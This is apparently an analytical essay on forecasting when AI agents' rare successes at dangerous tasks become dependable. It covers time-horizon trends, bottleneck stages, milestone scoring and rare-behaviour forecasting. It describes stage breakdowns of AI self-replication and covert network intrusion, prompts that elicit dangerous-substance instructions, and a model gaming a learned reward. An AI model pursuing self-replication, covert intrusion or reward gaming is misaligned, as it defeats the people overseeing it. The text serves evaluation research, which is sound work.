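Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a general reason to expect such signs in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Many people are trying to build powerful AI, and almost anything is easier to build in a slightly worse version that is slower, more expensive or less reliable. If the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will probably build it first. Christiano thought the history of technology mostly fits this pattern. His best counterexample was nuclear weapons, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones and a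 chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material.

For dangerous autonomy, the argument implies that agents that occasionally break into networks will appear before agents that do so dependably. Commercial pressure makes this order more likely, because companies can sell agents that are useful but unreliable.

One reply is that a new training method could skip the unreliable stage. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, learning to reason lengthened the horizon of DeepSeek's model at least 25-fold. Under the half-life model, a 25-fold longer horizon on a real task would raise the success rate from 1% to 83%. If the developer made the change between two releases, the public would never see an agent with a 20% success rate.

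Reasoning did not have that effect on METR's broader set of tasks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and Greenblatt puts the doubling time for that year at about 185 days, compared with about 210 historically. A new method can greatly improve one narrow skill while an agent's other weaknesses still limit its performance on tasks that need many skills. This supports Christiano's view for those tasks, but it is less reassuring about a task for which the agent lacks only the skill that the new method supplies.

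Christiano's argument also leaves open how long before the better version the worse one appears, and who gets to see it. The worse one could be an early version of the same model that never leaves the company. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) guessed from a METR chart that two unreleased Anthropic models were other versions of public ones, about three weeks of progress apart. A worse version that appeared only three weeks earlier would fit the argument but leave too little time to build protection.

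### What larger training runs did to the trend

Greenblatt's August 2025 review tested the reply to Christiano. Developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, which has a model practise tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments that this would produce very fast progress, such as a 50% horizon of eight hours by that date. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fast forecast was about 3.5 times too high. Growth sped up but without a sudden jump, even though several training runs were much larger than GPT-4's.

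Opus 4.6 passed the eight-hour mark in METR's measurements six months later. Its gain over Opus 4.5 looked like a jump, but the confidence interval is wide enough to allow for hardly any improvement. Understanding AI reports that METR's David Rein called the measurement extremely noisy, and concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. A few optimisation tasks also account for most of the apparent jump. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The lower figure is about 1.4 times Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, a gain slightly below what the 3.6-month trend gives for two and a half months.

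The next candidate was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR added an early version to its chart in May 2026, along with its warning about readings above 16 hours, so the model's horizon cannot show how large the step was. Observers have turned to an index that combines many benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's unreleased models show continuing acceleration, which rules out the view that Mythos was a single step up and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The company's public models alone could support that view. dprkay thinks there was a substantial jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

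METR's assessment of Anthropic also found that progress was roughly twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt's finding that 2025 had no large jump still holds, but it was a poor predictor of the pace in 2026. That year, an AI also completed a full simulated network attack for the first time.

### How much error the trend contains

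Every conversion to months assumes that the doubling time stays constant. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth models to METR's data. The models fit the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, going from 1% to 90% success would take about 16 months instead of about 20.

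Growth may also be slower outside METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation from June to October. Longer doubling times would give more warning of dangerous tasks that resemble this messy work. A cyber attack often resembles METR's tasks more closely, because an agent can check whether it has gained access. Running a research programme, which requires judgement about what to try next, is closer to Naam's examples.

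All horizons depend on human completion times, which are another source of error. METR estimated in its March note that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that when a researcher has to guess the time instead, 80% of guesses fall within a factor of four. Faisal reports that most human times in the November suite are estimates.

In calculating its time horizon trend, METR treats each task's human time as exactly known and ignores people's failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while varying both assumptions, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. That would change a ten-month estimate for going from rare to dependable success by at most about one month.

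The horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of warning at the current pace. Suppose an evaluator infers from an agent's horizon that it has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task, and so expects ten months before the chance reaches 50%. If the true horizon is 2.3 times longer, the chance is already 13% and only five and a half months remain. Testing the agent on the task itself would avoid this error, if the evaluator can build a safe version of it.

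ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the estimated doubling time could also be wrong.

Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 study is consistent with the exponential trend. They fit their statistical model without using release dates, and their estimates of the AI models' underlying ability track METR's horizons almost exactly when put on the same scale. For the strongest AI models, their success curves nearly match METR's. They disagree with METR mainly about the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

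They see no reason why difficulty couldn't level off again for tasks longer than those in METR's suite. If tasks that take a human a month were barely harder than tasks that take a week, an agent that had just become dependable on the week-long tasks would need only a small gain to manage the month-long ones. Both capabilities could then arrive in the same release, even if the models' underlying ability kept improving at a steady pace.

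## Can one missing skill hide an almost complete capability?

The formulas so far treat the steps of a task as roughly equal in difficulty. Real tasks are often uneven, and an agent may do nearly every part well but still fail because of a single part it can't do, called a bottleneck subtask. A tester who counts only finished tasks sees that the agent nearly always fails, but can't tell whether it lacks one skill or many.

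### Ten stages, one of them weak

Take a task with ten stages, all of which must succeed. An agent gets through nine of them 95% of the time and through the remaining one only 2% of the time. If the stages are independent, its chance of completing the task is

$$0.95^9 \times 0.02 \approx 0.63 \times 0.02 \approx 1.3\%$$

If the next model succeeds at the weak stage 80% of the time and nothing else changes, its chance of completing the task is 0.63 × 0.80, or about 50%.

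An agent that succeeded 65% of the time at every stage would also complete the task about 1.3% of the time. To reach 50%, it would have to improve to about 93% at all ten stages, while the other agent, with the same end-to-end score, needs to improve at only one.

Progress on the strong stages barely affects the score. If the first agent became perfect at all nine, it would still complete the task only 2% of the time.

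With a bottleneck, end-to-end success rises only in proportion to the success rate at the weak stage, which is more reassuring than ordinary compounding. Here it is 0.63 times that rate, so the agent completes the task 6% of the time if the rate rises to 10%, and 25% of the time if it rises to 40%. A sudden jump on the whole task therefore requires an equally sudden jump in the missing skill.

An agent can also get past a bottleneck by retrying, without gaining any new skill. If it can repeat the weak stage harmlessly and can tell when an attempt has succeeded, 80 independent tries with a 2% chance of success each give it an 80% chance of getting through.

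### Why the position of the weak stage matters

The weak stage's position doesn't affect the end-to-end score, but it greatly affects the average milestone score, which is the average number of stages completed per run. The table gives the average milestone score before and after the weak stage improves.

| Position of weak stage | Runs that reach stage ten | Average score, weak stage at 2% | Average score, weak stage at 80% |
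|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.3% | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Fifth | 1.3% | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| Tenth | 63% | 7.0 | 7.5 |

If the weak stage comes last, most runs reach it, and readers of the records see an agent that repeatedly stops just short of the goal. If the weak stage comes second, 98% of runs end there or earlier, so the six runs METR usually makes per task would have only an 11% chance of including one that got further.

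An early bottleneck can make the stronger agent look like the weaker one. The agent with 65% reliability at every stage would complete 1.8 stages on average, compared with 1.1 for the agent that lacks only the skill for the second stage. When a new model fixes that stage, the average rises from 1.1 to 6.6 in one release. A network intrusion could follow this pattern, because testers can't see how well an agent would move through the network if it can't get its first password.

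### Starting a run at every stage

Testers can avoid this problem by starting some runs at later stages, with the environment set up as if the agent had completed the earlier ones. In a simulated intrusion, they would give the agent a working password and place it inside the network. Ten runs at each of the ten stages would make 100 short runs. In the example, the agent would probably fail all ten runs at the weak stage and succeed in nine or ten at each of the others. If the weak stage came second, testers who relied on full runs would need about 530 of them to see ten attempts at the third stage.

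They can also let the agent work from the beginning and do the weak stage for it. The agent in the example would then finish 63% of the time, which is the success rate to expect once a later model fully masters the missing skill. The agent could also reach roughly that rate today with a human accomplice. A bottleneck therefore delays full autonomy but gives little protection against a criminal who can do that one part personally.

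Multiplying the separate results gives only a rough estimate of end-to-end success. The estimate may be too high because each separate test starts from a clean state, whereas an agent on a full run is affected by its own earlier mistakes. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, such mistakes made further errors more likely. The estimate may also be too low, because an agent that did the early stages itself has learned things about the network that help later, or may find a way around the weak stage that the testers missed.

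Small samples add further doubt, because ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 26%. At that rate, the agent in the example would already complete the whole task 16% of the time.

### What stage-by-stage tests have found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, applied this approach to self-replication in a benchmark called RepliBench. The benchmark splits self-replication into skills and tests simplified versions of them, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

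That average success rate doesn't show how close a model is to replicating itself. Suppose self-replication had four stages. A model that succeeded 60% of the time at each stage would get through all four 13% of the time. A model with two perfect stages and two at 20% would have the same average but get through all four only 4% of the time.

AISI therefore also broke the scores down by stage. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were strongest at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and keep access to them. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to carry out several actions in sequence unnoticed. Developers have since released much stronger models, so we can infer little from these results about which stages are still weak. But the results do show that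 testers can locate a bottleneck before any model completes the whole sequence.

In cybersecurity, AISI built a simulated network with nine flags, which are short pieces of text that mark an attacker's progress. It tested models on each flag in isolation and published results for the first three. Models increasingly found the easiest of these but rarely found the other two. The published results don't show whether the six later flags were even harder or whether models could already find some of them.

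Testers can supply a missing step, as AISI did in a biology test. It asked models to retrieve the pieces of a plasmid, a ring of DNA, from online databases. In the easy version it told them which database entries to fetch, and in the hard version they had to work that out themselves. By 2025, models could find the pieces without that help, but they still struggled to design a whole plasmid because, for example, they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

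Researchers have since built detailed stage scoring into tests of harmless work. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which is unrelated to RepliBench despite the name, tests agents on repeating published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. It divides the work on 39 claims into three stages with 3,128 checkpoints, about 80 per claim, and gives partial credit for each. Checkpoints help researchers find where a run went wrong, but they give no information about stages the agent never reached, unless some runs also start partway through.

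### The O-ring theory

Economists worked out the consequences of multiplying stages together long before anybody built AI agents. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the product. As *O-Ring Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, explains, the name comes from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Without the terms for capital and the number of workers, the equation is

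$$Y = B \, q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$$

Here $Y$ is expected output, $B$ is the value of a perfect product, and each $q$ is the share of that value that remains after one worker's task. If every $q$ is a probability of success and $B$ is 1, this is the formula for the ten-stage example. A firm can't replace one highly skilled worker with several less skilled ones, because extra workers don't undo the damage from a mistake.

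Kremer derived from this that firms will group highly skilled workers together, and that wages and output rise steeply with skill. A careful worker adds the most value among careful colleagues, who are less likely to waste that worker's effort through their own mistakes. The same reasoning applies to an agent's skills. If each of the nine other stages succeeds 50% of the time, raising the weak stage from 2% to 80% adds 0.15 percentage points to end-to-end success. If each succeeds 95% of the time, the same improvement adds 49 points.

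Developers therefore have the strongest reason to fix a bottleneck when everything else is nearly ready. If the missing skill is commercially useful, as recovering from a failed installation is, the last gap could attract a lot of investment and close faster than earlier ones did. Developers have less incentive to work on a skill that is useful mainly to criminals, although criminals may work on it themselves.

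Economies also have weak links. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* models how trouble at any point in a production chain can greatly reduce output when the inputs depend on one another. In *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, tasks that AI can't yet do limit output in a similar way. *GATE* uses one fixed number for how far human and AI labour complement each other, though its builders expect the real relationship to be more varied and to change over time. Such a model can represent a general limit on growth, but it can't predict when AI will gain a particular missing skill.

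The order of tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the gains from automation depend on how tasks are arranged in a workflow as well as the share AI can do, partly because handing work between people and AI is costly. If a step in the middle of a chain needs a person, the firm pays for a hand-off before and after it. Once AI can do that step, the firm can give AI the whole chain. The paper also cites work by Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in which O-ring production also makes automation arrive in lumps, but because workers move their time to the remaining tasks. A sudden rise in companies' use of agents is therefore weak evidence that the agents' abilities rose suddenly.

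### Judgement without quick feedback

In 2025, METR reported that AI models had trouble stringing steps together, which resembles uniform compounding. By November 2026, METR's tests also pointed to a missing skill. Kinniment and colleagues had added open-ended tasks in which nobody can quickly check whether an answer is good. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, one task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

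In the same summary, however, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design could meet the bar without being useful or the ratings covered different attempts. The safest reading is that models had improved considerably but did not yet produce work that METR would use.

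Training methods help explain why judgement lags. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer, as it can in mathematics and much of coding. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, because the results may take months to appear. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A fourth measure, on which models had no external tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change.

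Agents' performance inside AI companies is also uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If a project needed one such check and one such coding task, and the two outcomes were independent, an agent would complete both about 20% of the time. Raising the coding success rate to 79% would lift that to 62%. The weakness here is in engineering, so judgement isn't the only bottleneck left in AI research.

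In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still supply the missing judgement by setting priorities, choosing which ideas and results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

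This division of labour resembles a test in which the evaluator performs the stage the agent is weak at. An agent working alone could choose a bad question at the start of a research project and produce nothing of value, which would hide its other skills. Because people choose the questions, companies can see how well agents do everything that follows. An early bottleneck in AI research is therefore less likely to surprise the companies, though outsiders see only what the companies publish.

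A model's poor judgement gives less protection against cyber attacks, since an agent usually finds out at once whether a password works. But an intruder trying to stay hidden may learn that an action was too conspicuous only when the defenders respond, so a long covert intrusion could depend on the kind of judgement that is hardest for models to learn.

### Gradual or sudden improvement

If the missing skill improves at the usual pace, there should be time to notice its progress. Suppose the weak stage is a long task that follows Ord's half-life model. To raise its success rate from 2% to 80%, the agent's horizon for that skill would have to grow about 17.5-fold. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 15 months and several releases. The change in METR's ratings of test design over a year also suggests that models pass through an intermediate level, but there are only two verbal ratings,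 so we can't tell what happened between them.

The gap could close much faster if a developer found a way to check judgement automatically. For example, the developer might train one model to predict which experiments will succeed and use those predictions to reward another. It could then train judgement the way it trains coding now, to the extent that the predictions were accurate. If they were inaccurate, the second model could learn to get high predicted scores without choosing better experiments.

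Software around the model can also supply a missing skill, without a new model release. AISI found that the best scaffolds built by outsiders added almost 40% to the success rate on a set of software engineering problems in late 2024, though the advantage appeared to have shrunk since. AISI also raised one model's score on cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points with two weeks of work on its own scaffold. Neither gain is close to a jump from 2% to 80%, but both are averages over many tasks. A tool that supplied the missing step could improve success on a single task far more.

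Testing the weak stage repeatedly would help show whether it improves gradually or suddenly. Success rates of 2%, 10%, 30% and 60% over four releases would support gradual improvement, while rates of 0%, 0%, 0% and 80% would support a sudden jump. Testers would also need to grade quality on a scale, because a model's test designs could improve for years while all of them still counted as "not useful".

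The breadth of the improvement also matters. If models get better at several kinds of judgement that nobody trained them on, the skill is probably spreading from checkable work, and further gains are likely to track general progress. If they improve only at the one kind a developer has learned to score, a similar breakthrough could close another gap just as abruptly. METR's Matt Putz, who co-wrote the November update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

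## Do partial scores give earlier notice than success rates?

A success rate gives no credit for an almost complete attempt, so an agent can keep improving at a hard task while its score stays at zero. Partial scores start to rise earlier, but the rise is a useful warning only if evaluators can tell how much higher the score must get before the agent completes the whole task.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

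Researchers debated this question before AI agents could do much. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, on which smaller models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted them. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the same models improved smoothly with size.

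A made-up example shows how the scoring produces the jump. Five models attempt a problem with 20 independent steps, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong.

| Model | Steps right | Whole answer right | Right at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| B | 70% | 0.08% | 8% |
| C | 80% | 1.2% | 69% |
| D | 90% | 12% | almost 100% |
| E | 99% | 82% | almost 100% |

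Step accuracy rises by about ten percentage points from each model to the next. Someone who tried each model ten times and counted only complete answers would probably see no successes from A, B or C, one or two from D, and about eight from E.

The choice of score doesn't change what a model can do. A person who needs the whole answer gets almost nothing from model C and a great deal from model E, so for that person the jump is real. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) note in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that agents' tasks have the same structure, which makes the abilities of future models hard to predict. Schaeffer's reply is useful for safety because it raises the possibility that the smooth curve could have predicted the jump.

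### Ways to measure partial progress

Step accuracy is the share of an agent's actions that are correct. It is easiest to compute in games, where a program can work out the best moves from any position. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as accurate if it agrees with at least one best strategy. In real work the best moves are rarely known, since a programmer, for example, often has several sensible next edits. Testers need a substitute, such as the share of automatic tests that the code passes after each edit.

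A milestone score can give some parts of a task more weight than others. Khanal and colleagues split each of their tasks into three to six subtasks and computed

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the agent completes subtask $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. In one task, a program sends far too many queries to a database. Finding the cause is worth 0.25, reducing the queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the supplied tests 0.20. An agent that finds the cause and reduces the queries but damages the data and fails the tests scores 0.60, whereas pass-or-fail scoring would give it 0. The researchers chose the weights by judgement, and the score is not a probability.

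Evaluators can also let an agent try a task $k$ times and ask whether any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The last column of the table, pass@100, is already at 69% for model C, which almost always fails a single attempt. But the average success rate over a whole benchmark isn't enough to calculate pass@$k$, because, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, the average doesn't show how success varies between tasks. Suppose an agent averages 10%. If it has a 10% chance on every task, ten attempts at each will solve about 65% of them. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, ten attempts will still solve only 10%.

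Requiring success in all $k$ attempts measures dependability instead. Khanal and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but only 25% on all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, the second figure would have been about 2%. GPT-4o was therefore already dependable on some of the tasks, which can't be seen from the single-attempt average.

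Another measure needs no successful attempt at all. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An evaluator who has a correct solution, made up of tokens $x_1$ to $x_m$, can multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to them:

$$P(x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

This takes a single pass through the model and works even if the probability is one in a billion. But it covers only one wording of one solution, so a model that would solve the problem differently gets no credit, and a long agent task has an enormous number of possible solutions.

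Finally, evaluators can measure how well an agent does with help, either hints during the task or fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow kind of work. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) tried both on website tasks in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Giving Gemini models subgoals as they worked raised their success rate by about ten percentage points. Training the small open model Gemma3-12B with rewards for reaching milestones raised its success rate from 6.4% to 43.0%.

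Under Ord's half-life model, that second gain equals a 3.3-fold increase in time horizon, or about six months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. Fine-tuning a current model might show roughly what an ordinary model will do six months later. This forecast would hold only if later models improve at the same skill. Wang and colleagues were also trying to build a better agent, not to test a forecast.

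### Multiplying milestones

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to turn milestones into a probability in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They start the agent from a prepared state at each milestone, as in other stage-by-stage testing, and multiply the success rates:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1}\mid M_i)$$

$M_i$ means that the agent has passed milestone $i$, and $n$ is the number of milestones.

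Højmark and colleagues checked these estimates on ten tasks that agents could already complete some of the time. They mostly used GPT-4o, with 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs at each milestone. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent gave every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the true success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval on one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low.

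The estimates were too low because agents found routes to the answer that the milestones didn't cover. Underestimation is the dangerous error in a safety test, since the agent is more capable than estimated. Højmark and colleagues had also picked tasks whose parts depend closely on one another, which favours the method. They expect larger errors in work such as debugging a big program, where an agent can start with any of several faults. An intruder usually has a choice of routes through a network too.

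DeepMind's fallback for agents that fail a milestone was to have a human expert choose among the model's suggested actions. The estimate shrinks with every choice. If the expert takes the suggestion that the model ranked $i$-th, the method multiplies the estimate by

$$\frac{1}{i(i+1)}$$

Even using the agent's top suggestion therefore halves the estimate. An agent whose top suggestion was right at all ten steps of a task would get an estimate of 0.1%, although it would have finished the task without the expert. On Højmark and colleagues' tasks, these estimates bore little relation to the true success rates and were again too low.

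Accurate milestone rates would still leave the question of what happens when somebody tries many times. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed a DeepMind test in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. From those 40 failures, DeepMind had put the chance of completing the task in one full try below 1 in 2,700. The risk over a long campaign depends on what each failure costs. Let $p$ be a small probability of passing each of $k$ milestones, and let $B$ be a large number of attempts, each at a single milestone. While completion remains rare, its probability is roughly

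$$Bp^k \ \text{ if a failure erases all progress}, \qquad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!} \ \text{ if the agent keeps its progress}$$

If each failure erases all of the agent's progress, the 40 failures show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same 40 failures support the 1% limit for only ten attempts.

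The difference grows quickly with more attempts. At that confidence level, forty failures are compatible with a true success rate of 8.8% at every milestone. An agent with that rate and 100 attempts would complete the task about 0.6% of the time if it had to start again after each failure, and 98% if it didn't. Many attacks are closer to the second case, because a stolen password usually still works after the next step fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume that an agent in real use is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was in the test. They can't check this assumption with the test.

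Milestone scores look better for ranking agents. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) tested seven agents on 35 tasks that required them to learn something by experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded most often, at 41.4%, and four others succeeded at most 8.6% of the time. Scores for partial progress ranged from 64.4 down to 16.3 and ranked the agents in the same order, so the stronger agents also got further in the runs they failed. This is encouraging, but it compares different agents at one moment, so it doesn't show how far in advance of success an agent's partial score would rise.

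### Extrapolating from rare cases

When one success is enough to cause harm, the best of many attempts matters more than the average. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict that best result in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They studied prompts that might get a model to give instructions for making dangerous substances. A prompt that fails in every test may still have a small probability of working, and they measured that probability for each prompt.

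They then took the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and fitted a straight line:

$$-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big) = a\ln n + b$$

Only one prompt in $n$ has a probability of $Q(n)$ or higher, so $Q(n)$ approximates the highest probability among $n$ prompts. Fitting a line gives $a$ and $b$, and extending that line gives a forecast for far more prompts than anyone has tested.

Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in $10^6$ tries and the best of 1,000 works once in $10^4$. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The best of 10,000 prompts would then work about once in 460 tries, and the best of 100,000 about once in 60. An evaluator who saw only failures in 1,000 tests could forecast that the model would sometimes give the instructions when many more people used it.

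Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on 19 substances, with 100,000 prompts written by another model. When they used 900 prompts to predict the most effective of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler one that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of only the most effective ones. This supports forecasting from the most effective prompts, since typical prompts are a poor guide to them.

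Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular text, which takes little compute. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the best prompt would work more than half the time. For an agent, each sample would be a whole run that might take hours, so measuring very small probabilities this way would take far more time and compute.

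The method also forecasts what one fixed model will do when it gets more prompts of the same kind. It can't predict what the next model will do, and Jones and colleagues did not test it against attackers who change their prompts after seeing what fails. It is therefore better suited to judging whether a model is safe to release widely than to warning of a future ability.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for predicting how future models would score on benchmarks. It did this by backtesting, which means making forecasts from older data and checking them against known results. Some methods predicted a model's benchmark score directly from its release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. These measures included a single number that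 summarises results on many benchmarks and an Elo rating, which is calculated from people's choices between two models' answers.

"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then uses that rating to predict its scores on agent benchmarks in software engineering, hacking and AI research. On the software benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, it forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would score 87%, and agents built with little effort to draw out the model's abilities would score 54%. Both forecasts are for the same date and benchmark, so the 33-point difference comes from how much work goes into the agent around the model.

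Such forecasts need a benchmark on which earlier models had some success, because forecasters can't estimate how scores depend on ability if every earlier score is zero. This seriously limits their use for a dangerous task that no model has completed.

### High step accuracy with almost no success

*LUMINA* shows that a model can earn a fairly high partial score and still fail almost every time. Rakhsha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on three simple games they built. As the games got longer, the success rate fell almost to zero in some settings, while step accuracy, the share of moves that were correct, stayed above 60%.

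In a 20-step game that allows no mistakes, 60% step accuracy gives the success rate of model A in the table, and a model needs about 97% to have an even chance of winning. In one game of this kind, the model had to delete items from a list, working from left to right, and could not restore an item it had deleted by mistake. In another game, the model had to cross a grid, and a wrong move could add a few moves without ending the attempt. Because the relation between step accuracy and success differed between the games, 60% step accuracy can correspond to different success rates even for the same model.

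Rakhsha and colleagues also gave the models hints from a program, which told them what to do next, described the current position, or replaced the game history with a short summary. Most hints helped, but the summary helped the two smaller models and hurt the two larger ones. An evaluator who relied on success with that hint could have underestimated the larger models. The models are small and old by current standards, and the games are artificial, so the exact figures matter less than the lack of a stable relation.

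Training can also change how partial scores relate to success rates. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared small Qwen3 models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with many turns. One test scored the next actions that both versions of the 4-billion-parameter model chose from the same positions. The trained version did better in only 46.8% of positions in a programming task and 42.8% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. Yet with eight attempts and all the turns allowed, it solved 59.0% of the programming tasks, up from 48.3% before training, and 72.4% of the lake games, up from 61.6%.

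During training on the programming task, the average reward for the whole task rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. Someone watching only step quality would have seen a decline while the agent was becoming more capable.

The improvement came mostly from better recovery from mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action and let each version continue, the trained version finished the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% before training. This fits the earlier arithmetic of repaired mistakes. Accuracy on ordinary steps did not rise, so whether there is any warning depends on which partial score is used.

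More attempts by the untrained model would not have revealed the full gain either. The trained version stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, whereas earlier work on single-answer problems had found that training mainly made models better at producing solutions they could already reach. A likely reason is that a long run needs many plausible actions in the right combination. The untrained model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's individual actions, but the probability it assigned to the trained model's successful runs as a whole was about $e^{228}$ times lower than under the trained model. Occasional success in repeated sampling is still good evidence that a model has an ability, but a lack of success is weak evidence that further training won't produce it.

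The trained model also lost its advantage when it had few turns. With a quarter of the usual number, it solved 29.2% of the programming tasks in eight attempts, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model. A tester who stopped runs early to save money would have concluded that training had made the agent worse.

### Calibrating a partial score

A smooth partial score gives warning only if evaluators already know which end-to-end success rate corresponds to each score. If they work this out after a dangerous model arrives, they can explain the jump in success rate but can't prepare for it.

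They can build the mapping from harmless tasks that current models sometimes complete. They would measure both the partial score and the success rate for several models, preferably including saved versions from different points in training. They would then use the curve to predict the next model's success rate before testing it. The most important measure is how often the prediction is too low, because that determines how early they should act. In their comparison, Højmark and colleagues did part of this for milestones and found errors that nobody could have seen from the milestone results alone.

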